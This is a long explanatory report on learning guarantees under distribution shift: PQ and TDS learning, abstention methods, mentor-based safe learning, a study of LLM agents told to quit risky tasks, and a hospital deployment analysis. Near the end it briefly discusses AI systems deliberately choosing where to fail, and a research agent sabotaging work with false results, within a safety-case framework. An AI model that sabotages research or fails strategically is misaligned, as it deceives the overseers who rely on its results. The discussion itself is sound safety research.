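Many lower bounds rest on unproved hypotheses, and one of the best known turned out to be false in October 2026. In the satisfiability problem, a computer must decide whether some assignment of true or false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst-case time grows exponentially with n (Cook, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, 2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with an algorithm for conditions that involve three variables each. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than n. An internal research version of the company's Claude model found the algorithm, and the proof has a computer-checked version.

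OpenAI announced a similar result at about the same time. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm saves time. The algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger input. The result therefore doesn't help anyone solve practical problems faster, although it removes the premise of lower bounds that assume the exponential time hypothesis (ETH).

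The results also don't affect NP-hardness. An algorithm that takes 2^√n steps would refute the hypothesis, but it would not run in polynomial time, because 2^√n eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. The evidence that DNFs are hard to learn comes partly from a different assumption, about random logical formulas. A judge who relies on a lower bound should find out which assumption it depends on and whether that assumption has been refuted.

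A better running time can also make no practical difference. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, discusses a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The algorithm reduces the exponent on a logarithm in the running time from 1 to very slightly less. Even with a billion inputs and equal constants, that would save less than one step in a billion. Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to use it soon, but thinks the ideas behind such results may eventually have practical value.

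### Assuming something about A's patients only

Efficient learners exist if hospital A's patients follow a known, well-behaved distribution, and these learners need no assumption about hospital B's patients. These conditions suit the two hospitals because A has plenty of its own records to examine, while B's patients may change.

Even then, the error limit can greatly affect the running time. If a halfspace is correct for everyone and A's patients follow a Gaussian, the TDS learner of Klivans and colleagues takes d^O(log 1/ε) steps, where O means at most some constant times what follows. If no halfspace is perfect, the best known time is about d^(1/ε²). Both are polynomial in d once ε is fixed. With d = 100, an error limit of 1 per cent, logarithms to base 2 and constants set to one, the first is about 2 × 10^13 steps, or a few hours at a billion steps a second, and the second is 10^20,000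 steps.

In November 2026, Stavropoulos proved that the second case cannot become as fast as the first, at least for learners that must satisfy shift multiaccuracy, the condition that limits how often the classifier disagrees with each rule at B. For halfspaces and Gaussian data, these learners need d^Ω(1/ε) steps. The previous lower bound for TDS learning of halfspaces had only log(1/ε) in the exponent. With constants set to one, the new bound is 10^20 steps at an error limit of 10 per cent and 10^200 steps at 1 per cent. A machine that does 10^18 steps a second would take about 100 seconds to do 10^20 steps.

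The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which use only averages of limited accuracy, never individual records. Many common methods work this way, including moment matching and gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks. The parity learner above does not, because it solves equations using individual records. No statistical query algorithm can learn parities efficiently.

Without any shift, matching the best halfspace to within ε also takes d^Ω(1/ε²) steps in the statistical query model. This lower bound suggests relaxing the accuracy requirement. Stavropoulos cites a 2015 result that a learner can finish in polynomial time if it may make slightly more errors than the best halfspace, such as 1.1 times as many, plus ε. If the best halfspace errs on 5 per cent of patients, that means accepting errors on 5.5 per cent, plus ε.

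In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues published Iterative Chow Filtering, the most general efficient method for PQ learning. It refuses patients until no polynomial's average at B exceeds R times its average at A.

If each refusal removes a share of B's patients at least R times as large as the share of A's patients it removes, the total share removed at A is at most 1/R, because the total share removed at B cannot exceed 1. With R = 5, the learner refuses at most 20 per cent of A's patients.

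The procedure's guarantee holds if the true rule has a pair of low-degree sandwiching polynomials. The first efficient PQ learners required the average squared gap between the two polynomials to be small. The new method requires only a small average gap, which polynomials of lower degree can achieve. The table gives running times for fixed limits on error and rejection, assuming one rule is correct at both hospitals.

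| Class of rules | A's patients | New running time | Previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of a polynomial of degree 2 | Uniform yes-or-no answers | A fixed power of d | 2^O(d) |
| Sign of a polynomial of any fixed degree | Gaussian | A fixed power of d | 2 to some power of d |
| Combinations of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave (one peak and thin tails) | A fixed power of d | None |
| DNFs of size s | Uniform yes-or-no answers | d^O(log² s) | About d^√s |
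| Logic circuits of size s and depth t | Uniform yes-or-no answers | d^((log s)^O(t)) | About d^(√s × (log s)^O(t)), for formulas only |

### How much a better exponent is worth

The fourth row describes an exponential improvement, since √s grows exponentially faster than log² s. But if we set the constants and hidden factors to one and use base-2 logarithms, the two exponents are equal at s = 65,536, and the new bound is smaller only above that size, apart from trivial formulas with one or two conjunctions. For s = 1,000 and d = 100, the old bound is about 10^63 steps and the new one about 10^199. For a million conjunctions and the same d, the old bound is about 10^2,000 steps and the new one about 10^795.

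For 100 questions, the new bound becomes better than the old one only where both are too large to be practical, larger even than a table of all 2^100 possible records. The true constants could shift the crossing point in either direction, and the algorithm may run much faster than its bound, but the theorem alone gives no reason to expect it to finish this year.

Under the same assumption about A's patients, ordinary learning of DNFs already had a similar kind of running time, in which the exponent grows like a power of a logarithm. In May 2026, Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed that protecting against any test distribution doesn't take exponentially more time, which had been an open possibility. Researchers looking for a practical method therefore know that the shift itself isn't the main obstacle for this class.

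The first three rows may matter more to users, because the old running times were exponential in d or there was no algorithm at all. Even there, the fixed power of d can be large, and it depends on the error limit. The assumption about A's patients also matters, because real questionnaires rarely have uniform answers. Someone who reports a fever, for example, is more likely to report a headache.

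### Asking for more labels

A learner can also avoid the hardness results by using label queries. Before the learner sees B's records, Klivans and colleagues let it request the correct label of any input that could occur at A. With these queries, it can PQ-learn halfspaces in polynomial time without any assumption about either distribution.

For a halfspace whose boundary passes through the centre, the learner generates random Gaussian inputs and queries their labels. Averaging the inputs with positive labels gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary, to any desired precision with enough queries.

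Suppose every record has length 1 and the estimated direction is within a distance of 0.1 of the true one. A patient's distance from the estimated boundary then differs from their distance from the true boundary by at most 0.1. If the learner answers exactly when a patient is at least 0.2 from the estimated boundary, every patient it answers for is on the same side of both boundaries. It also answers for every patient at least 0.3 from the true boundary.

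Many of A's patients may be closer than that, so the learner first applies a Forster transform, which stretches and turns the space so that a reasonable share of A's records lies well away from the boundary. It handles those patients, sets them aside, and repeats this with the rest until only a share ε of A's patients remains. The learner then applies the same sequence of transforms to B's patients and refuses anyone whom no stage can handle.

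Hospital A can rarely answer such queries, because it would have to find a patient with exactly the requested record and treat them. A company that trains an image classifier can generate an image and ask a person what it shows, but a random image may have no sensible label. Queries are most practical when a slow simulation or an expensive test can supply the correct answer for any input.

### When worst-case theory ranks algorithms wrongly

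A worst-case bound describes the hardest input of a given size, which may never occur. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis*, a survey article, gives linear programming as the most famous example. The simplex method, which dates from the 1940s, routinely solves problems with millions of variables. In 1972, Klee and Minty constructed problems on which it takes exponential time. The ellipsoid method was the first with a polynomial worst-case bound, but it is too slow in practice to compete with the simplex method. Someone who compared only the bounds would choose the wrong method for fitting a halfspace to A's records.

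Clustering, or dividing data into natural groups, shows a similar gap. Almost every precise version of it is NP-hard, yet simple programs usually find sensible groups. One explanation is that clustering is "hard only when it doesn't matter", because the difficult cases have no natural groups to find. Researchers have proved a version of this. For several standard clustering problems, polynomial-time algorithms find the best grouping if changing the distances, each by a factor of up to 2, never alters that grouping.

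ERM may also be fast in practice. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a blog post on teaching the subject, notes that current tools solve or approximate many practical cases of NP-complete problems well, and describes NP-completeness as a starting point for trying other approaches. Rejectron might therefore run quickly on many real datasets, even though it depends on an NP-hard search.

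An algorithm analysed only on typical inputs may fail on others, even ones that look easier. Suppose each pair of people in a large network knows each other with probability one half, except for a hidden group in which everyone does. If the group is large enough, its members have the most acquaintances, so we can find them by counting. But this method can fail if someone removes acquaintances between members and outsiders, even though that makes the group more distinct. A learner whose proof requires Gaussian records at A may depend on that assumption in the same way. With a worst-case guarantee, users don't need to know which inputs matter, which is a great advantage when they can't predict B's patients.

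### Slow answers and wrong answers

Suppose an algorithm has only an exponential bound on its running time but has always finished quickly. One argument for relying on it is that users can see whether it works, so they don't need a proof unless someone is trying to make it fail. The objection is that a hard case may come up later, or a change of context may make many tasks harder at once. Users would then have to notice the change and either allow more computing time or switch to another method.

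Users can meet this objection for running time by setting a limit. B can give the program a day and keep its current practice if the program hasn't finished by then. Programs that verify neural networks already use time limits, and their users know which problems were left unsolved, so nobody would mistake a missing answer for a safe one. A delay can still do harm in an emergency, and an attacker might submit inputs that make the program slow.

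A wrong answer gives no such warning. Suppose B speeds up Rejectron by replacing the exact search with a heuristic. If the heuristic misses a rule that fits A's records and disagrees with the classifier on 20 per cent of B's patients, the algorithm stops too early and answers for all of them. The program finishes on time and its output looks normal, but up to a fifth of its answers may be wrong. Good results on earlier datasets don't rule this out, because B has no outcomes to check the new results against.

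B can often get the speed without this risk by using a solver that reports its progress. Many solvers for NP-hard problems track the best solution found so far and a proven limit on how good any solution can be. Suppose the solver stops early but has proved that every rule in the class that fits A's records disagrees with the classifier on at most 3 per cent of B's records. If the true rule is in the class, the classifier errs on at most 3 per cent of B's records.

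Heuristic versions of Slice-and-Dice usually provide no such limit. B can check for excessive refusals of A's patients by running the heuristic on fresh records from A and measuring how many it refuses. But if the heuristic refuses almost none of B's patients, they may resemble A's, or the heuristic may have failed to find the difference.

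## Neural networks and systems that act over time

The efficient learners described so far handle halfspaces, DNFs and similarly simple rules. Programs that read medical scans are usually neural networks, and some newer systems carry out a series of actions instead of answering one question. Researchers have begun to extend the guarantees to both, but only for small cases.

### Certified learning for small networks

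A neural network with one hidden layer passes a patient's measurements to a set of neurons. Each neuron computes its own weighted sum of the measurements and applies a fixed function, called the activation, to that sum. The network's output is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. A sigmoid activation rises smoothly from 0 to 1, while a ReLU replaces negative sums with zero. Deeper networks have several such layers, each using the outputs of the one before.

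Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, gave the first efficient TDS learners for networks of this kind. The networks predict a number, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure, and the error is the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. If the learner accepts B's records, its predictor satisfies

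error at B ≤ opt + λ + ε,

where opt and λ are defined as before, but with this measure of error.

Moment matching would be too slow here, because 100 measurements have about 47 trillion products of up to ten factors. A kernel avoids listing them. It is a formula for the similarity of two records, x and z. For example, (1 + x·z)^10 takes about a hundred multiplications to compute, yet it equals a weighted sum over all 47 trillion products. The learner uses a kernel of this type as follows:

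1. Draw reference records from both hospitals, and describe every patient by their similarity to each of these records.
2. Using A's outcomes, find the weighted sum of similarities that predicts them best.
3. With fresh records from both hospitals, find the weighted sum of similarities whose average square is largest at B relative to A.
4. Reject if this ratio exceeds 1 by more than a small tolerance. Otherwise, return the predictor from step 2.

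Step 3 is a standard eigenvalue problem, which a computer can solve quickly. To see why the method works, let f* be the network that achieves λ. Some weighted sum of similarities is close to f* on the reference records of both hospitals. The difference between that sum and the learned predictor is also a weighted sum of similarities. If f* and the predictor both fit A's outcomes well, this difference is small at A. Step 3 covers every weighted sum, including this difference, so it is also small at B.

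The table shows running times when all of A's records lie within a fixed distance of the centre. Each running time is the factor shown multiplied by a fixed power of the number of measurements, with constants set to one and logarithms to base 2.

| Network | Factor | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, sigmoid | A fixed power of 1/ε | A power of 10 | The same power of 100 |
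| A single ReLU neuron | 2^(1/ε) | 1,024 | 10^30 |
| Two hidden layers, sigmoid | 2^(log² 1/ε) | 2,100 | 2 × 10^13 |
| Three hidden layers, sigmoid | 2^(log³ 1/ε) | 10^11 | 10^88 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons, any activation with limited slope | 2^(63/ε) | 10^190 | 10^1,900 |

Only the running time in the first row is polynomial in every parameter. Even so, these times match the best known for learning the same networks without shift. If A's records are unbounded, as with a Gaussian, the running time is a power of the number of measurements, and the exponent grows with the number of neurons in the first layer.

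The theorem assumes nothing about B's records but requires A's to be hypercontractive, which roughly means that no polynomial of the measurements gets most of its size from a few extreme patients. Without this condition, two samples from A could differ so much that the learner would reject A's own patients. Outcomes at B must also be bounded, or at least rarely extreme. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some limit of this kind is necessary, because a patient too rare to appear in B's records could have an outcome large enough to dominate the average error.

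### From small networks to deployed ones

A network with 20 measurements and one hidden layer of 50 neurons has 1,050 weights, while the open language models in an experiment described below have between 8 billion and 70 billion. Depth is a greater obstacle than size alone. The first row of the table allows many neurons if their output weights are small in total, but for general activations, each extra layer doubles the exponent, so with 30 layers and ε = 0.1 the factor is at least 2 to the power of 5 billion.

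The data requirements are impractical even in the polynomial case. Suppose outcomes lie between −1 and 1, and the hospitals want an excess error of at most 0.1 with 99 per cent confidence. If every other quantity in the formula has its smallest permitted value and the unstated constant is one, the learner needs about 29 million reference records from each hospital and another 4 × 10^28 from each for step 3. Halving the excess error multiplies the second number by at least 4,096. At this setting, the learner also rejects B in step 4 if any of the average squares is more than 0.0008 per cent higher there than at A, which would rule out almost every real hospital. A practical version could use fewer records and a looser test, but the proof would not cover it.

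Bounds based on VC dimension similarly become uninformative for large networks. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million parameters, and the VC dimension of common designs is at least roughly as large as their parameter count. For a network of this size, the classical bound stays above 100 per cent until A has about 1.7 billion labelled scans. Rejectron's bound on accepted errors needs about 116 billion scans from each hospital to fall below 100 per cent. If the network works well with far fewer scans, these theorems can't explain why.

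The learner of Chandrasekaran and colleagues is also limited because it returns a weighted sum of similarities rather than a neural network. This sum predicts about as well as the best network in the class, but a company that has already trained a network can't use the theorem to certify it. Exact verification applies to a finished network, but it proves only that small changes to an input don't change the network's answer.

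For a general-purpose system, the two distributions and the concept class may be unclear. Nobody has described a manageable class of rules that contains the right response to every request a language model receives, so nobody can argue that λ is small. Developers also often keep the training data private. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* adds that a request may be unlike anything in a model's final training data but familiar from the much larger body of text used earlier. An outside judge would not know which records to compare with B's.

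### When an error changes what comes next

Suppose doctors adjust the dose of a drug on each day of a 30-day course, and a program learns to copy them. If it chooses a wrong dose on 1 day in 1,000, about 3 per cent of patients receive at least one wrong dose. A wrong dose also changes the patient's condition the next day. The patient may then be unlike anyone in the records the program learned from, because the doctors would not have let that condition arise, and the program's later doses become less reliable. The program's own errors can therefore cause a distribution shift.

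Abstaining is also harder for systems that act over time. If a classifier abstains on a scan, a doctor can read it later, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard, and a patient may suffer if a treatment stops partway through. The system has to abstain before its first serious error, while someone can still take over.

Goel and colleagues address the first difficulty with SeqRejectron, which extends Rejectron to sequences of actions. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each situation, and the expert policy is the one that the doctors follow. The learner has complete courses of treatment from A, with measurements and doses. From B it has the daily measurements of patients whom doctors treated under the same policy, but not the doses. The drug may affect patients at B differently. Two quantities measure the learner's success:

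- The **stopping rate** is the probability that the program stops before the end of a course at A.
- The **stopped regret** is the program's expected cost at B before it stops, minus the expert's expected cost at B up to the point where the same stopping rule would have halted the expert.

The algorithm keeps every policy in a chosen class that agrees with all the doses in A's records. It picks one of them as the base policy and a few others as validators. At B it follows the base policy and stops as soon as any validator would choose a different dose.

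The expert is one of the policies that fit A's records, but the learner doesn't know which. It therefore uses B's records to choose validators so that, whichever candidate is the expert, on nearly all of B's courses at least one validator disagrees with the base policy no later than the expert does. Until a validator disagrees, the program gives the same doses that the doctors would have given, so its patients develop as they would under the doctors' care. Records of the doctors' own patients are therefore enough to check the program.

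The proof that a few validators suffice resembles the one for conformal prediction. Suppose we draw 80 validators and one rival policy at random from the same distribution. On any given course, the chance that the rival disagrees with the base policy before any validator does is at most 1 in 81. The minimax theorem from game theory then implies that some way of choosing validators works against every rival. The number of validators required doesn't depend on the length of the course or the size of the class.

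### A bound for a course of treatment

Let |Π| be the number of policies in the class, m and n the numbers of courses from A and B, and C the highest possible cost of a course. The user chooses η, the tolerated share of late stops. If the program finds the validators exactly and 2/η is a whole number, then with 99 per cent confidence

stopping rate ≤ Z/m

stopped regret ≤ C × (η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n)

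where Z = (18/η + 1) × ln|Π| + 6.2.

Suppose the class contains a million policies, each hospital has records of a million courses, and η is 0.025. Then Z is about 9,970, and the program stops in at most 1 per cent of courses at A. If a course has a loss of 1 when a wrong dose kills the patient and 0 otherwise, C is 1 and the stopped regret is at most 7.7 per cent. The guarantee allows up to 77 more deaths per 1,000 patients than under the doctors. Limiting excess deaths to 1 in 100,000 patients would take about 270 trillion courses from each hospital, according to Goel and colleagues' simplified bound. They also prove that the bound's dependence on the number of courses is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors.

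These formulas don't depend on the length of the course. This is an advance over applying Rejectron separately on each day, which would multiply the amount of data needed by the square of the number of days, or by 900 for a 30-day course. But the formulas hold only if the expert always chooses the same dose in the same situation. If the expert sometimes varies the dose at random, the program must add up small disagreements over time and stop when the total exceeds a set limit. In the bound for that case, halving the part that depends on A's records takes 16 times as many courses.

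As in PQ learning, the guarantee limits how often the program stops at A but not at B, so it may stop in nearly every course at B. The method also needs records of experts working in the new setting, and these may not exist before the system goes into use.

### SeqRejectron in simulated tasks

Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version on two control tasks and three video games. They trained an expert on both the original and a harder version of each task, and a base policy on 30 demonstrations from the original. In the harder versions, for example, the pendulum was 40 per cent heavier and the walking robot's motors had 60 per cent less torque. When the program stopped, the expert took over. The table shows the fraction of the score gap between the base policy and the expert that this closed.

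| Task | Gap closed in the harder version | Stopped in the original version |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| Walking robot | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing validators carefully made a clear difference only in the pendulum task. In the original version, with stops limited to 5 per cent, carefully chosen validators left 0.2 per cent of the gap, compared with 27 per cent for randomly chosen ones. In the other four tasks, random validators and a simple vote among policies did as well as carefully chosen validators, within the margin of error.

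Whether the validators could disagree at all mattered more. For the walking robot, validators trained to differ from the base policy on the new inputs closed 51 per cent of the gap, while near-copies of the base policy closed 16 per cent. Stopping also failed when a disturbance left no visible trace. After a single shove at the start, the robot's later situations looked familiar, and the method closed none of the gap. In one variant of Space Invaders, handing over late gave a worse result than never stopping, because the expert could no longer rescue the game.

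### Asking a mentor before an irreversible error

Another approach lets the system learn during use and ask a human mentor for help. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees try every action to see what happens, which is unacceptable if an action can kill someone. Some outside help or assumption is unavoidable, because no learner can do better than guess when one untried action leads to lasting success, another leads to lasting disaster, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand.

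*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first proves that a mentor alone isn't enough. In its model, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the system must keep the product of these chances high. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million decisions and 1,000 questions to the mentor. The system must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Even if a wrong action causes catastrophe with probability at most 1 in 20,000, the risk accumulates until the system has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of finishing safely, while the mentor would finish safely every time.

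The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a class that is learnable when no error is catastrophic. It also requires local generalization, meaning that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation raises the risk by at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. The system runs an ordinary learning algorithm and follows its proposed action only if the mentor has taken that action in a situation within a small distance r; otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm limits the number of errors, and each error adds at most L × r to the risk, so the total extra risk can go to zero as the number of decisions grows.

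Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended this to systems whose actions change later situations permanently. Regret here is the difference in total reward between the mentor and the system when both begin in the same situation. They proved that over T steps, with n measurements describing each situation, both the regret and the number of questions grow at most like

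T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

apart from logarithms and constants. Since the exponent is below 1, the regret per step and the share of steps with a question both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first proof that a system can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without ever starting over.

The share of steps with a question approaches zero extremely slowly when situations are complex. With one measurement and constants set to one, the formula allows about 32,000 questions in a million steps. With 20 measurements it allows about 720,000, and the share falls to 10 per cent only after 10^42 steps. The system must also measure distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector.

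*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and assumes instead that abstaining is always safe. Acting earns at most 1 per step but can lose any amount, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. The algorithm tries actions near familiar situations, avoids regions where acting has caused harm, and abstains when a situation is far from any familiar one. Its average regret goes to zero if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Liaw and Plaut also prove that a learner that always acts at the first opportunity can have infinite expected regret, and that no learner can succeed if every situation is very unfamiliar. The assumption that abstaining is safe suits a trading program that can leave its money in the bank, but not a surgical robot in the middle of an operation.

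### Telling language models to quit

Language models that use tools can already quit a task if told to. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The requests were harmless but left out important details, and the simulator steered each task towards likely failures. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

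Mentioning that the model could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. A stronger instruction required the model to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences or needed more information to act safely. This instruction raised safety by 0.40 on average and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The effect varied greatly between models, and newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

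| Model | Safety, before and after | Helpfulness, before and after | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.88 → 1.30 | 1.05 → 0.92 | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 → 0.40 | 0.76 → 0.85 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three-quarters of the tasks and lost almost no helpfulness. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that models mostly quit tasks they would have handled badly. The smallest Llama model never quit, so adding the quit instruction to its prompt would not have protected a user.

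Plaut, who took part in the study, points out that it didn't test an instruction to be careful that left out quitting, so some of the gain may come from the general warning. The study also used only one benchmark. And because the model itself decides when to quit, a model pursuing some other aim could carry on. Plaut responds that asking for help should be part of how developers train a system, and isn't meant to catch a system that is already misbehaving.

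### Borrowed designs

Few people expect current theorems to cover large models directly. Plaut sees theory as a source of "conceptual signposts" for practical systems, and SeqRejectron provides some evidence for this view. Its proof relies on validators that fit the training data and can disagree on the new inputs. Someone who knew only that ensembles are useful might have trained several near-copies of one policy, an approach that did much worse on the walking robot.

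The opposing view is that a design taken from a theorem without its assumptions is just another heuristic. Experiments with the video game CoinRun show how such a design can fail. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right. When researchers moved the coin, the program ran past it to the wall. They then let the program hand control to a mentor when it seemed uncertain, but using disagreement within an ensemble to decide when to hand over worked no better than choosing at random. Perhaps all the ensemble's members had learned to run right. In theory, a member that goes for the coin would fit the training data equally well and would have disagreed, but ordinary training may never produce one.

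| Design | What the proof relies on | What a large system usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Stop when validators disagree | Every policy in the class that fits the data, including the expert's | A few networks trained in similar ways |
| Ask when the situation is unfamiliar | Exact distances, and actions that carry over between similar situations | An imperfect detector |
| Abstain when unsure | Abstaining never does harm | An instruction to quit, perhaps with the task half done |

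The second view is the right one for someone who has to rely on a particular system. The proof gives no bound on that system's errors, so evidence of its safety has to come from tests. The proof still helps testers decide what to try. For a disagreement rule, they can construct situations like the moved coin, where two policies fit the training data equally well but call for different actions, and count how often the validators flag them. For a system that hands over to a person, they can delay the handover in steps of a few seconds to find when the person can no longer prevent an accident.

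## Putting the evidence together in a decision to deploy

No theorem covers everything that happens when a hospital uses a classifier, so someone at B has to weigh the guarantee alongside test results and medical judgement. Suppose B sees 100,000 patients a year who might receive the treatment, and a PQ learner has produced a classifier whose accepted errors are at most 1 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. On B's own records, the classifier refuses to classify 15 per cent of patients, so it would decide 85,000 cases a year and leave 15,000 to doctors.

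### A thousand permitted errors

A limit of 1 per cent allows about 1,000 wrong decisions a year. The true number may be much lower, but B can't assume that until it has its own outcome data.

Whether 1,000 errors are too many depends partly on how cases are decided now. Suppose B's doctors currently decide every case, spend ten minutes on each, and get 0.5 per cent wrong, which is 500 errors a year. If the cases that the classifier refuses are no harder than the rest, the doctors will make 75 errors on them. The yearly total could then reach 1,075, or 575 more than today. The doctors would save about 14,200 hours a year, which is about 25 hours for each possible extra error.

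If the treatment is a skin cream, an error leads to a second appointment and a few weeks of itching. That matters far less than 25 hours of a doctor's time, so B can deploy the classifier even if it does as badly as the theorem allows. If the treatment is an operation that kills the patients it doesn't suit, no saving of time justifies up to 575 extra deaths.

If the doctors are less accurate and get 2 per cent of cases wrong, they make 2,000 errors a year now, and the hospital would make at most 1,300 with the classifier. Greater harm per error then strengthens the case for deployment. B therefore needs to measure its doctors' error rate as carefully as the classifier's.

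The share of cases that go to doctors also matters. The table again assumes that doctors get 0.5 per cent of cases wrong. The last column shows how bad an error can be, measured in doctors' time, before the worst case outweighs the saving.

| Sent to doctors | Decided by the classifier | Highest error rate among those | Hours saved | Possible extra errors | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
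| 15% | 85,000 | 1.2% | 14,167 | 575 | 25 hours |
| 60% | 40,000 | 2.5% | 6,667 | 800 | 8 hours |
| 95% | 5,000 | 20% | 833 | 975 | 51 minutes |

Referring more cases to doctors doesn't tighten the guarantee, which counts errors as a share of all patients. A hospital in the last row would gain little from using the classifier.

The remaining 1 per cent chance that the bound is false is also too high. If an unlucky sample has made the bound false, the classifier could be wrong in all 85,000 cases, so a 1 per cent chance of this adds up to 850 expected errors, almost as many as the bound itself allows. But with 10 million records from each hospital, reducing δ from one in a hundred to one in a million raises Rejectron's bound by only about a thousandth of a percentage point.

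B can also restrict what the classifier does unaided. Suppose it predicts benefit for 8,500 of the 85,000 patients. B could send all of these to a surgeon and let the classifier decide alone only when it predicts no benefit, telling those patients to return if their symptoms persist after a month. B still saves 12,750 hours, and nobody has an operation because of a prediction alone. The classifier can still wrongly turn away patients who would benefit, but most of them can have the operation later. If the disease can kill within a month, however, missing an operation can be fatal, just as having an unnecessary one can. The surgeon also has to judge each case independently, because simply approving the prediction would add no protection.

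### Auditing the premises

All these figures depend on the theorem's premises. Before deployment, B should record the evidence for each premise and what would show it to be false.

| Premise | Evidence before use | Warning sign in use |
|---|---|---|
| A's records are an independent sample with correct outcomes | Data: look for duplicates and recheck a random sample of outcomes | Rechecked files contradict the recorded outcomes |
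| B's future patients come from the same source as the records it submitted | Data: compare recent months with earlier ones | The share of refusals moves away from 15% |
| The program carries out the steps in the proof | Data: the solver's proven limits, and cases with known answers | A second program gives different results |
| The labelling rule is the same at both hospitals | Expert argument: same technique, dose, equipment and definition of success | Errors on patients who closely resemble many of A's |
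| Some rule in the class is right about everyone | Some data: a rule must fit all of A's records. Beyond that, expert argument from physiology | No rule in the class fits A's records and B's new outcomes together |

B can check the first three premises without its own outcomes, but not the fourth. B's doctors need to ask how often their surgeons perform the operation, whether the two laboratories measure the blood marker in the same way, and whether both hospitals judge success after the same number of months. If the hospitals differ on these points, B should collect its own outcomes before it uses the classifier.

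The marker levels at which errors occur help to identify their cause. If A's records show that hundreds of patients with levels around 35 benefited, but B's patients at that level do not, the labelling rule has probably changed. If B's errors instead occur at very low levels, where A had no patients, the class of single cut-offs is probably too simple.

### What tests and heuristics add

B can't tell from the theorem whether its premises still hold, so B needs to keep testing the classifier for as long as it is in use. B could pick 100 of the classifier's decisions at random each month and check whether they were right. If the guarantee holds, the error rate is at most 1.2 per cent, and five or more errors in 100 would occur in fewer than 1 per cent of months. B can therefore treat five or more errors as an alarm and return to its old practice while it investigates. The alarm would go off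 in 98 per cent of months if the true error rate were 10 per cent, but in only 56 per cent if it were 5 per cent, so a smaller increase might take several months to notice.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) recommends a similar arrangement for AI systems in general. A monitor checks during use whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold, and a trustworthy backup takes over if they don't. B's backup is its doctors, so B has to keep enough of them in practice to take back 85,000 cases a year.

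Heuristic methods can cover inputs that the theorem does not. A detector that examines the original scans might detect a new scanner even when the change does not affect the measurements the classifier uses. Colleagues can also try to construct patient cases that the classifier gets wrong, then work out which of the theorem's premises each case violates.

However, several checks together can still be weak evidence, because they can all miss the same problems, as the program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. The Alignment Project's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from an international fund for AI safety, warns that evidence may look independent when it comes from a single source. A detector trained on A's records has this weakness. If those records omit something that matters, the detector and the classifier may fail on the same patients.

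### Errors where they do most harm

A limit on the average error rate does not control which patients the errors affect. Suppose a wrong answer would kill 100 of B's 100,000 patients and merely inconvenience the rest. If errors fell at random, the classifier would be wrong about one of the 100 in a typical year. But the guarantee would still hold if the classifier were wrong about all 100, because that would be only a tenth of the permitted errors.

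Errors could concentrate in dangerous conditions without anybody intending it, because those conditions may be rare and a learner would then see few examples of them. A person who can alter records could also steer errors towards particular patients. PQ learning limits how many errors such an adversary can cause, even one who chooses the test set, but it doesn't prevent the adversary from choosing the most harmful errors.

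More capable AI systems could also choose where to fail, a concern that UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, raises in a 2025 research agenda. The institute hopes to use asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will produce a system with a desired property if it has enough data, computing power and time. Learning theory usually provides such a guarantee for all but a share ε of cases and treats the failures in that share as random, which they would not be if the model chose them.

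Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where such a guarantee would fit into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it with false results. The developers train it through debates in which one model argues for an answer, another looks for weaknesses, and human judgements determine the reward. The safety case has to establish four claims:

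1. Training has taught the models to play the debate game well.
2. Models that play it well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below ε during use.
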